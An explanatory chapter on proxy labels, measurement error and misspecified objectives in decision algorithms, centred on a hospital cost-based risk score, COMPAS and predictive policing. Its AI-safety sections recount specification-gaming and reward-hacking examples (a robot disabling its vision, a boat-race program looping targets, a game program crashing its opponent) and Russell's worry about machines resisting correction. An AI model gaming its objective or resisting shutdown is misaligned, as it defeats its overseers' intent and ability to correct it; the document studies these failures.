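A decision-maker may also care about several outcomes when the label records only one. Researchers call this omitted payoffs bias. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial weighs the risk of a new offence against other considerations, such as the defendant's culpability and the value of liberty. Suppose two defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of reoffending, and only one would lose a job and the care of two children if detained. They get the same risk score, but a judge may reasonably release only that defendant.

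*Ground(less) Truth* doesn't include omitted payoffs among its five errors, and they can remain after all five have been addressed. Even if the software had measured and predicted crime perfectly, it would still have left out the children. Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment that helps to find such gaps, the Oracle Test, in which you imagine a model that predicts the label without error and list what would still worry you. Chouldechova and colleagues applied it to child welfare software and found problems of measurement, such as whether the label captures harm to a child. Green and Chen argued that more accurate risk scores in courts may not lead to better policy if people overlook the defendant's freedom.

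If a label measures risk well and the mistake is letting risk settle the decision, calling this a failure of measurement stretches the term. The measurement view covers such a case only if we say that the label was supposed to measure something larger, such as "whether this person ought to go free", and many people would deny that this is a quantity.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

"The data were wrong" can mean that some entries are false, or that even accurate entries measure the wrong quantity.

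The narrow claim is wrong about the hospital algorithm, because the insurance records accurately showed what patients' care cost. Checking every bill would not have changed the scores.

Arrests fit the narrow claim better. Whether someone commits an offence within two years and whether police arrest them in that time are both yes-or-no facts about the same person. If we treat arrest records as a list of offences, each mismatch is a definite error, and statisticians have well-developed methods for dealing with such errors.

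Some cases fall in between. Human Rights Watch found that the UK's Universal Credit system, which pays benefits according to income, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. In the example Jacobs and Wallach quote, someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April seemed to earn £2,000 a month and could lose benefits. Each payment was correct and everybody agrees on what a monthly wage is, but the system's figure for monthly income was wrong. The developers could have found the error by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

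Only the broad claim, then, fits the health-care algorithm, and it requires more of critics, who have to say what the concept is. "Need" might mean how ill patients are now, how likely they are to get worse, or how much a nurse's help would do for them, and a hospital can't use a validation study to decide which of these it wants. The broad claim also becomes too easy to make if critics choose the concept after seeing the results, because they can then call almost any disappointing system a bad measurement of something. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this by accepting the hospital's own stated aim.

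### What it takes to correct a proxy label

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a system into two steps. First, developers use a measurement model to estimate the target from one or more labels. Then they train a prediction model on that estimate. Held-back data can test only the prediction model, because the target isn't in the data. A team that trains directly on a label is still using a measurement model, one in which H and Y are equal, usually without writing it down.

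Statistical correction replaces that assumption with a more realistic one, known as an error model. The mildest allows only for random noise, which leaves predictions unbiased. The next allows different rates of error for people who did and didn't offend. Let a be the share of non-offenders whom police wrongly arrest, and b the share of offenders whom they miss. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = a + (1 − a − b) × P(H = 1 | X)

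and, turned round,

P(H = 1 | X) = (P(Y = 1 | X) − a) / (1 − a − b)

If police wrongly arrest 1 per cent of people who commit no crime and miss 60 per cent of those who do, a predicted 14 per cent chance of arrest implies a (0.14 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.60), or 33 per cent, chance of crime. As long as these two error rates are the same for everybody and add up to less than 1, the correction changes the risk estimates but not the order in which they rank people.

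In the third and most troublesome error model, the rates differ between groups of people. In a district where police miss only 40 per cent of offenders, the same 14 per cent forecast for arrest means a 22 per cent risk of crime. Ranking people correctly therefore requires separate values of a and b for each district.

Those rates can't come from the arrest file. If there were no false arrests, an arrest rate of 8 per cent in a district could mean that 10 per cent of people offended and police caught 80 per cent of them, that 20 per cent offended and police caught 40 per cent, or that 80 per cent offended and police caught 10 per cent. More arrest records wouldn't help distinguish between these possibilities. Likewise, m(X), the mismatch defined at the start, can't be corrected without some information about the target from outside the label.

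An independent validation sample is the most direct source of information about the measurement error. A hospital could send a nurse to examine 500 patients and compare the findings with their costs. It would have to pick the patients at random across the whole range of scores, because if doctors chose the ones who looked ill, the sample would leave out patients whose illness the doctors had missed. Small samples also give imprecise estimates for the groups where the mismatch matters. In a hospital like the one in the 2019 study, only about 60 of the 500 patients would be Black.

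When nobody can observe the target, researchers sometimes combine several imperfect measures. Hui and Walter published a method in 1980 that estimates the error rates of medical tests without any test known to be right. In its simplest form, two groups with different rates of disease take the same two tests. Each group produces four combinations of results, and so three independent frequencies. The six frequencies are enough to find six unknowns: the rate of disease in each group and, for each test, the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears.

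The method works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate in both groups. If costs and diagnosis codes were used as the two measures of need, they would fail the first condition, because both understate the need of a patient who can't get to a clinic. They would fail the second if one group had worse access to care. The outside information here consists of assumptions about the tests, and if those are false, the correction will be wrong.

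A team that can't defend a particular error rate for its labels can still calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn its conclusions. Fogliato and colleagues developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for comparisons of fairness between groups. It can identify conclusions that deserve little trust, such as one that fails if police miss a few more offenders in one district than in another, but it doesn't correct the labels.

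The remaining repair is to collect or construct a new label, which needs validating as much as the old one did. Platforms collect new labels when they ask users which posts they want to see, and a hospital would do so by examining all its patients. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed an approach that takes less effort. They use experts' decisions as the label for the kinds of cases that experts consistently decide the same way, and keep the recorded outcome for the rest. This brings in knowledge that the records lack, but if all the experts share a prejudice, the new label will include it.

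### A test for predicting the wrong quantity

The test Coston proposed in January 2026 requires no measure of the target. It assesses only discriminant validity. The user names an outcome the system should not be predicting, such as race, and one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target. The test then compares how well the scores predict each.

The logic resembles that of a placebo test. If patients who took a dummy pill feel as much better as those who took the drug, the improvement didn't come from the drug. Similarly, if scores meant to predict success at law school predict race just as well, there is reason to doubt that they measure success. We should expect some connection with race in an unequal society, so Coston asks only that the scores predict the acceptable outcomes better than they predict race.

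The test has four steps.

1. Convert the scores separately into a probability for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For every person, calculate the error, or loss, of each of these probabilities.
3. With one acceptable outcome, subtract its loss from the loss for the forbidden outcome. With several, rank all the losses for each person.
4. Pass the system only if the forbidden outcome has clearly higher losses, by a margin that chance would rarely produce.

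The starting hypothesis is that the system predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as an acceptable one, so passing requires evidence to the contrary. If the hypothesis is true, the system should pass no more than 5 per cent of the time. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on American law school data. She trained an ordinary statistical model on admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year marks would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year marks, final marks and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three of these outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students and better than all three for only 2.4 per cent. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91 per cent of students.

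Coston also trained a model with a technique that penalises it whenever a second model can recover race from its internal workings. That model also failed the test for race. Without the conversion in the first step, both models would have passed. She takes this to suggest that raw scores can hide information about race that the conversion reveals.

The result could also arise because 93 per cent of students in these data were white. A score that contained no information would convert to a 93 per cent chance of being white and a 50 per cent chance of above-median marks for every student. On log loss, the measure of error in Coston's main analysis, those guesses have average losses of about 0.25 and 0.69, so the useless score would seem to predict race far better than marks. The conversion therefore doesn't correct for the imbalance between white and non-white students.

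The concern about race still applies to the ordinary model. Its scores reached 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year marks on the standard measure of ranking, where guessing gives 0.5. Unequal group sizes don't inflate this measure. The penalised model's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, so its result may be due more to the make-up of the data than to the scores.

The second trial used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. Coston stressed that re-arrest is a questionable stand-in for crime and that she used it only to illustrate the method. COMPAS failed the test for being under 25, which leaves open whether the scores do more than pick out young defendants. It also narrowly failed the test for race. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the starting hypothesis were true, was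 0.0255, above the threshold of 0.025 that she used because she was running two tests. If she had tested only race, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

Passing the test would have shown little about crime. The test relies on the user's judgement that the acceptable outcome reflects the target better than the forbidden one does. It can't reveal a mismatch between the acceptable outcome and the target, as Coston points out for re-arrest. The hospital algorithm might well have passed with high cost as the acceptable outcome and race as the forbidden one, because its scores did predict cost.

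## The view that these are misspecified objectives

UnitedHealth defended its algorithm by pointing out that it predicted cost very well, as its designers had intended. Researchers in AI safety could accept this and still count the algorithm as a failure, because they would say it met the wrong objective.

An objective includes the label, the loss function and the rule that turns scores into decisions, so this reading covers faults that are hard to describe as bad measurement. A court that detains every defendant above a fixed risk score ignores the defendants' children, even if the scores are right. The UK's liver score counts survival only up to five years, even if every survival record is accurate and the model predicts perfectly.

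### Accidents caused by a wrong objective

Much of the vocabulary comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to move discussion away from superintelligent machines and towards problems that engineers could already experiment on, which they called accidents. They defined an accident in two ways. One definition is unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process or make some other error in building the system. (An objective function is the formula that training tries to maximise or minimise, and a loss function is one example.) The other definition covers cases where the designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

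They sort accidents by where the work went wrong:

1. The designer wrote down the wrong objective. Maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".
2. The designer knows the right objective, or can check it by asking a person, but checking costs too much to do often. The system then extrapolates badly from a few checks.
3. The objective is right, but the data are poor or the model is too simple.

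Amodei and colleagues use an office cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its path, because the objective gives the vase no weight. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. They call the broken vase a negative side effect and the disabled vision reward hacking, and both result from a wrong objective. A robot that can't ask about every object may also throw away somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers, but that problem comes from the difficulty of checking.

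The hospital algorithm had the wrong objective in this sense. More data would have made its cost forecasts more accurate without changing the mismatch m(X). The effort of checking also contributed to the problem, since a nurse could have judged how much care a patient needed, but not for every patient every year.

The case fits less well with what Amodei and colleagues expected in 2016. They thought that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential for harm. The hospital score left most decisions to doctors, yet the doctors corrected little of its bias. Amodei and colleagues also treated fairness as a separate problem, and they supported work on it but did not cover it. By contrast, Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), writing about fairness in *No computation without representation*, described the cost label as both a mis-specified objective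 function and a source of unfair bias. They think a more diverse team might have noticed the fault before release. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence about who designed the algorithm.

### Whether the hospital algorithm gamed its proxy

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, discuss the hospital algorithm in a chapter on "rogue AIs", as a case of proxy gaming. In proxy gaming, designers give a system a measurable goal that seems to track the intended one, and the system finds a way to achieve the measurable goal without the intended one. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for every rat's tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program found a spot where it could hit the same three targets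 repeatedly. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored more points than it would have by racing.

They write that the hospital algorithm used recent health-care costs as "one factor" in assessing a patient's risk, and that much more money is spent on white patients than on Black patients with the same needs. The algorithm therefore gave the same rating to a white patient and a considerably sicker Black patient. They conclude that this reduced the number of Black patients recognised as needing extra care to less than half of what it should have been.

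The statements about spending and ratings broadly match the 2019 study. "Less than half" also has a basis in the study, since 17.7 per cent is less than half of 46.5 per cent. But the 46.5 per cent came from a simulation and is not a count of the people a hospital should have enrolled.

Calling cost "one factor" is a more serious mistake, because past costs were among the inputs but future cost was the label. If cost had been only a factor, the developers could have fixed the problem by removing it or giving it less weight. But without past costs among its inputs, the model would still have used age, diagnoses and medicines to forecast spending.

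The hospital algorithm forecast costs as its developers had planned, so "gaming" doesn't describe the case either. By contrast, the Hanoi residents changed their behaviour to earn the reward, and the boat program found a strategy its designers had not foreseen. Hendrycks and colleagues explain all their examples by Goodhart's law and write that the link between high costs and poor health tends to collapse once people use costs as a proxy for health. In the hospital's records, sicker patients still cost more. But the link had always been weaker for Black patients, and this caused the problem without any optimiser having to exploit it.

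Rudner and Toner distinguish misspecified objectives from specification gaming, which they define as one failure that can follow after somebody has written an objective down. Their examples include a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software, and a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing rubbish to its handler and learned to hide the rubbish and tear off small pieces. By this definition, the hospital algorithm had a misspecified objective but did not game it. The case is good evidence that organisations choose poor proxies, but it doesn't show that capable systems exploit them.

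### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system does in use (the revealed specification). For the hospital algorithm these were roughly as follows:

- Ideal: offer places to the patients who would benefit most.
- Design: make the error in forecasting next year's spending as small as possible, and put forward everyone above the 97th percentile.
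- Revealed: the patients at the top did go on to have high costs, and the Black patients among them were sicker than white patients with the same scores.

The revealed specification was close to the design. Almost all of the trouble lay in the gap between the design and the ideal, which a test of accuracy can't detect. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply an older pair of engineering terms for this distinction to AI. Verification means checking whether a team built the system right, and validation means checking whether it built the right system. They report that the algorithm's developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their choice of label concealed it. Two of the four, Andrew Smart and Abigail Jacobs, had earlier explained the same case as a product of social structure and as a failure of measurement, so these explanations don't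 come from opposing groups of researchers.

The ideal specification can itself be a proxy for a further goal. The hospital wanted to select patients who would benefit from a nurse's help, but it used need as a proxy for benefit, and the developers then used cost as a proxy for need. Even a perfect prediction of need would not have fully matched benefit, because some very sick patients gain little from a nurse's help.

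An Amazon hiring tool shows the same pattern. The company wanted it to rate strong candidates highly, but it learned from the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, so its objective was in effect to rate similar people highly. In use, it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", which engineers discovered only after several months. Rudner and Toner add that it is unclear how much the company relied on the tool. They think crude errors, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug, usually come to light before deployment, while subtler ones may appear only over a long time or on a large scale.

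### Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that designers shouldn't build systems that treat their objective as final, because designers so often write down the wrong one. He calls the usual approach to AI the standard model. People supply an objective, and a machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. He includes statistical work that minimises an expected loss, so the standard model covers a forecast of medical spending as well as a chess program.

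The standard model works for chess because winning is all that the program's designers want from a game. Outside such artificial settings, Russell sees very little chance that anyone can specify an objective completely and correctly. His example is medical treatment, where patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers all have preferences that nobody knows at the start.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, also by Russell, proposes three principles for a replacement. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers study this arrangement as an "assistance game", in which a person knows the payoffs and the machine must infer them while trying to maximise them. A machine with this uncertainty has no reason to stop people from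 switching it off, and may have a reason to let them, because their decision is evidence about what they want.

Russell is mainly concerned with far more capable machines that might resist correction. The hospital algorithm could not resist correction, and any hospital could have stopped using it. But an objective can become fixed even when the machine does nothing to protect it. Developers trained the algorithm to predict cost, hospitals bought it, and the Society of Actuaries judged competing products by how well they forecast cost, so nobody in that chain was prompted to question the label. Russell would judge a system by the consequences of using it, and by that standard the actuaries evaluated the products on the wrong measure.

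His claims about social media are less well supported. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states that algorithms which maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into becoming more predictable, and that this may be adding to polarisation. The large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on polarisation. There is much better evidence that clicks are a poor guide to which political posts people want to see than that feeds are changing their users.

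### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied why people can't write down everything they want from someone else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a misspecified objective to an incomplete contract. When a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which states what the agent must do in every possible situation. Because contracts written in this spirit end up complex and strange, as *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes when it takes up the comparison, real contracts leave gaps.

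Incomplete contracts still work most of the time, because courts, professional standards and ordinary expectations fill the gaps. Suppose a hospital hires a nurse to phone the fifty patients with the highest bills. The nurse learns of a much sicker patient who is missing from the list because she can't get to the clinic. Most managers would expect the nurse to tell them, although the contract doesn't mention it. An algorithm that produces the list has no such expectation to meet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can do what people do when they use outside institutions and norms to fill a contract's gaps.

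Russell points out that the analogy is limited because a machine, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own. Bonuses and penalties, which take up much of the economics of contracts, are therefore irrelevant. The part about filling gaps still applies. With a simple risk score, the people around the software have to fill them. At the hospital in the 2019 study, the doctors who had that chance changed very little.

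### What the reading recommends

The first recommendation is to state the purpose before choosing a label, without reference to the available data. At CarCorp the teams restated their purpose each time the data fell short, until they defined a good lead as one with a credit score above 500. A written purpose would have shown how far they had moved from their original aim, though it would not have produced better data. Rudner and Toner suggest asking what objective somebody has specified and what perverse behaviour optimising it could encourage. The second question is easy to answer for the hospital algorithm, since a forecast of cost favours people whose care has been expensive.

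Designers should also treat the objective as provisional. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the written objective as only one piece of evidence about what is good. Rudner and Toner report that this makes systems more cautious and more likely to seek correction in unfamiliar situations. Two other approaches avoid writing down the objective. A system can imitate what people do, or it can learn from their judgements, as when a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people had compared hundreds of pairs of video clips.

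Training a system to imitate past decisions may not help where those decisions are the problem, as they were at Amazon. It may work better to train on judgements made for the purpose. Doctors could compare pairs of patients and say which needs more help, for example, though their existing blind spots would affect their answers. Rudner and Toner warn that the available methods are often costly or hard to apply, and that none guarantees that a system will do what its designers want.

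A provisional objective is of little use unless someone has the authority to change it. Kroll and colleagues draw on the history of industrial disasters, including the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Permission to raise concerns was not enough, and an organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive. Appointing an official devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. A hospital might decide, for example, to stop automatic selection if two groups with equal scores differ by more than a tenth in their number of chronic conditions. Its contract with the software supplier would have to allow this.

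Finally, somebody should monitor outcomes that the objective leaves out. For the hospital, these might be blood tests and emergency admissions among the patients it turned away, and for the liver scheme, survival beyond the fifth year. Amodei and colleagues foresaw the difficulty in their example of the vase. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking it, but nobody can list everything else in an office that a robot can break. A monitoring team faces the same problem, so it will tend to catch the harms somebody has already thought of.

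### Uncertainty about the objective of a risk score

It isn't clear what it would mean for a risk score, which is a number, to be uncertain about its objective. A hospital could add a margin of error and forecast that a patient will cost $30,000, give or take $8,000, but this would only express uncertainty about the label. However narrow the margin, it doesn't show whether cost was the right quantity to forecast.

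Uncertainty about the objective would mean considering several candidate labels. Suppose a care programme has one place left and two patients could take it. The hospital doesn't know whether spending or illness better indicates how much each patient would benefit, and thinks the two equally likely. The figures are invented and give the benefit in arbitrary units.

| Patient | Benefit if spending is the better guide | Benefit if illness is the better guide |
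|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 9 |

The expected benefit of choosing patient i is

p × B_i(spending) + (1 − p) × B_i(illness)

where p is the probability that spending is the better guide and B_i is the benefit in the table. At p = 0.5 this gives 6 for P and 6.5 for Q, so Q gets the place. Nothing about this decision is tentative. The hospital has only replaced one fixed objective with another, the weighted average of the two. Russell accepts that uncertainty which can't be resolved averages out like this, but adds that the averaging is no longer valid when more evidence can arrive.

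Suppose a nurse can examine both patients first and find out which guide is right. The hospital will then choose P in one case and Q in the other, for an expected benefit of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The examination is worth up to 3 units of benefit, so the hospital should ask the nurse before deciding if the examination's drawbacks amount to less than that.

Applied to a whole hospital, the scheme might run like this:

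1. Train one model for each candidate label, for instance total cost, avoidable cost and flare-ups of chronic conditions.
2. Enrol the patients whom every model ranks above the cut-off.
3. Have a nurse examine the patients on whom the models disagree before anyone decides.
4. Have the nurse also examine a small random sample of the patients whom every model ranks low.
5. Give more weight to the labels that agree with the nurse's findings, and drop any that keep disagreeing.

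Two theoretical papers lend this some support. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) recommends that researchers avoid loss functions that rank all options in a single order when the stakes are high, and that systems in such uses sometimes show uncertainty about the best action. The scheme does this by ranking one patient above another only when all the labels agree. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game in which a machine may defer to a human supervisor. If the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for a machine that is certain of what the supervisor wants, so uncertainty is necessary for deference, though it may not be sufficient. The paper concludes that designers should avoid models that give only single-number predictions. A risk score can't defer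 by itself, however, so the hospital has to write deferral into its decision rule.

Step 4 includes a random sample because all the candidate labels may share a fault. Someone with kidney disease who never sees a doctor has low costs, no hospital admissions and no recorded diagnosis, so the models will all wrongly predict low need for that patient. The nurse's examination also requires a definition of need, so although the scheme makes the hospital less dependent on any one label, the hospital must still decide what the programme is for.

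### When the stand-in is what the organisation wanted

All this assumes that the organisation made a mistake, but perhaps it got what it wanted. Care management programmes are partly meant to reduce costs, and a platform that keeps people scrolling can show them more advertisements. In that case, UnitedHealth's reply could be a complete defence.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) make this point against the 2016 paper in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compared its categories with real incidents and found that describing failures as accidents depends on "an assumption of benevolent designer intent". They argue that the reward that benefits the organisation deploying a system is sometimes inherently harmful to another group, and that the organisation may know this. One of their examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a class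 action over the exposure of subscribers' viewing records. American law protects such records unusually well, which gave subscribers legal grounds to object. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that protection, and they note that complaints with weaker legal backing, such as those about screen addiction among young people, have changed little so far.

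Some of their cases also had causes that could not be found by examining an objective function. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

The criticism has some force even under the 2016 paper's own definitions. Its second definition of an accident requires unexpected results, so harm that an organisation knows about and continues to cause is a policy. The racial gap in the cost scores may have been unexpected before October 2019, but a company that has kept selling cost forecasts as measures of health need since then can hardly say it did not expect the gap. Obermeyer told the Senate in 2024 that such algorithms were still in use. According to Nikita Bier, X also knew about the effect of angry replies.

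Rudner and Toner allow for such cases when they note that a well-specified objective can still do harm if the designer is malicious or indifferent. But their example shows how easily an analyst can assume a purpose for someone else. They write that a platform's ideal specification would presumably be to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone, though users might prefer a platform that didn't maximise engagement at all.

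### Objectives, information and principals

The best reply is that an objective is only ever misspecified relative to somebody's purpose. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds this into the definition. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, also starts from principals and agents, with a person as the principal and an AI system as the agent. Misalignment can then arise along three axes:

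- Objectives: the formal objective differs from what the principal wants.
- Information: the principal can't observe, understand or verify what the system does.
- Principals: several people or groups have a stake in the system, and they want different things.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. A system could have a perfect objective that nobody can verify, or it could serve one group faithfully and openly at another's expense. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, a broad class that includes developers, companies, regulators and users, from stakeholders, whom the system affects. He argues that the worst failures are likely where the two groups are made up of different people.

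Predictive policing has faults on all three axes. Its intended goal, charitably described, is to reduce crime, but the software predicts where crime is likely to happen. Because nobody can observe future crime, the software relies on past arrests, which track police activity better than they track offending. People in heavily policed districts know things about those arrests that the developers don't, but have the least power to correct the software. The feedback loop in the records compounds these faults.

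LaCroix describes two substitutions, in which future crime stands in for the crime that patrols could prevent, and recorded incidents stand in for crime. The second gets most of the attention, and it is the only one that the filter designed by Ensign and colleagues addresses. But even with a perfect map of future crime, a police force would not know where an extra patrol would prevent the most crime. Correcting both substitutions would still not give residents a say in whether they want more patrols.

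LaCroix classifies failures and presents no new data. He concludes that a system can only be aligned enough, for certain people and with certain trade-offs, and never aligned in general. By contrast, he thinks AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because its target was narrow and few people had conflicting stakes in it. The hospital algorithm also had a narrow task, but hospitals, insurers, the manufacturer and patients wanted different things from it.

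Applied to the cases, the question of whose purpose a label serves gets different answers:

| Label | A purpose it serves fairly well | A purpose it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's spending | Forecasting an insurer's bills | Finding the sickest patients |
| Clicks, replies and other reactions | Keeping people on a platform | Showing people the political posts they want to see |
| Survival within five years | Preventing deaths on the waiting list | Adding the most years of life |
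| Recorded incidents | Forecasting what patrols will record | Finding out where crime happens |

This reply saves the reading but leaves it incomplete. If every objective is misspecified relative to some purpose, calling one misspecified is uninformative until the critic says whose purpose is at stake and why it should count. Russell faces the same difficulty when he writes that machines should pursue "our" objectives, and he lists how to weigh one person's preferences against another's among the open problems. That is a question for politics and law rather than for any method of specification, and the people with the most to lose usually have the least influence over the answer.

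The misspecified-objective view fits the hospital algorithm well, though. The hospital's stated aim was to help the patients who would benefit most, and total cost was a poor target for that aim. Total cost wasn't the best label for saving money either, since the model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on avoidable cost was better at finding avoidable costs.

The view that the objective is misspecified is weaker for social media. Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform for longer, which earns the platform money. Engagement alone may not best serve even this commercial interest, since using survey answers can also help to keep users. Apart from this, a platform that ranks by engagement has specified its objective correctly, but its interests conflict with those of its users.

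An organisation's response to learning of the harm gives some indication of whether it chose the wrong target by mistake. Optum's staff helped to build a better label, which suggests that the original choice was a mistake. Evidence that the company then sold a version using the new label would be stronger, but in 2024 Obermeyer still couldn't tell whether it had.

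## Does better optimisation of a proxy make the outcome worse?

Suppose a hospital replaces its cost-based software with a version that forecasts spending far more accurately. If spending is a faulty measure, like a scale that reads five kilograms light for some people, the new version reproduces the same fault more exactly and the harm levels off. People who call spending a misspecified objective often expect the harm to keep growing, because they think optimising the wrong quantity harder does more damage to the right one.

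This expectation is usually called Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) states it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That sentence covers two processes. In one, someone picks the highest-scoring cases from a list without changing them. In the other, people or machines change what they do to raise the score, as Kerr's clerks did when they overpaid claims.

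### Picking the top of a list

The label Y is the target, need (H), plus a discrepancy (D). A person can rank at the top because H is high, D is high, or both, so people at the top usually need less than their labels imply. If H and D are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, people whose label is four units above average are, on average, two units above average in need. A stricter cut-off still selects needier people, but their labels overstate their need by more.

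That changes if very large discrepancies are more common. Suppose need runs from 0 to 10, and a billing error adds 100 to one record in every thousand. A hospital that selects the tenth of patients with the highest recorded need gets mostly ill people, but if it selects only the top thousandth, every patient it takes has a billing error, and the group is no sicker than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, which describes how often extreme gaps occur. Their proof assumes that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not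 change the kind of effect when extreme values are rare in both.

Spending was still a useful proxy for health needs at the cut-off that hospitals used. The patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues' cost model ranked highest had three and a half times as many active chronic conditions as a random group of the same size would have had.

### When an extra input makes a forecast worse

Even on a fixed list, though, the mismatch isn't quite a fixed error, because it depends on what the model knows. Add an input Z to the existing inputs X, and the error that matters splits as before:

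E[(H − E[Y|X,Z])²] = E[(H − E[H|X,Z])²] + E[m(X,Z)²]

Adding Z can shrink the first term by helping to predict the target, and never enlarges it. It can also enlarge the second term, which it never shrinks. Without Z, the model treats people with the same X alike, so overstatements for some cancel understatements for others. Adding Z separates these people, so the mismatches no longer cancel.

Among people with the same X, let Z shift the expected label by c and the expected target by h. If both shifts are the same for everyone, the first term falls in proportion to h² and the second rises in proportion to (c − h)². Suppose that living in a heavily policed district raises the chance of arrest by ten percentage points. This number and the others are invented.

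| Effect of the district on the chance of offending (h) | Gain, h² | Loss, (10 − h)² | Forecast of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 points | 36 | 16 | Better |
| +3 points | 9 | 49 | Worse |
| −2 points | 4 | 144 | Much worse |

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves the forecast of the target when, among people who are alike in the other inputs, that input rises with the label and falls with the target, or the reverse. Their proof assumes that the forecast is linear in the input. The last row of the table meets this condition. The middle row shows that including an input can also worsen the forecast when both effects have the same sign. An analyst can calculate c from the records but has to make an assumption about h, because nobody recorded the target.

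The researchers first tested this on a simulated population. A person's neighbourhood and behaviour each had a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests, in standard units, and the researchers varied the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. Adding neighbourhood to a model that already used past arrests always improved the forecast of new arrests, but it worsened the forecast of behaviour when neighbourhood's effect on behaviour was below a threshold. That threshold works out at about 0.38 with these settings, so the extra input can do harm even when the effect is not very weak.

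They then used 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county, from 2013 to 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age, the number of past arrests and whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The other left out the area. Since the county had no record of who went on to offend, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated it with the formula

P(offends) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

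Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 elsewhere, and ρ sets how the area relates to offending. Under this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 per cent chance of offending if Z is 0. If Z is 1, the chance is 21 per cent when ρ is −1 and 67 per cent when ρ is 1. The model without Z predicted offending better when ρ was negative, and the model with Z did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The experiment doesn't establish which value of ρ is right, so a court that adds location to a risk score to improve its predictions is assuming that ρ is sufficiently positive.

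In the health experiment, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a measure of the target: they counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they trained two models to predict that year's costs. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs and demographics such as age, sex and race.

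The simpler model, which left out 22 predictors, enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but using it also brings the effects of unequal access to care into the prediction. A hospital that can't change its label may therefore do better by giving the software less information. The researchers removed all 22 predictors together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and the data are synthetic.

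Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that additional inputs cannot increase the expected error when the label differs from the target only by independent noise. An additional input also doesn't increase the error when it is informative enough about the target, as in the first row of the table. Manski's argument that more information never harms a decision holds under either condition, but it can fail when the label is biased.

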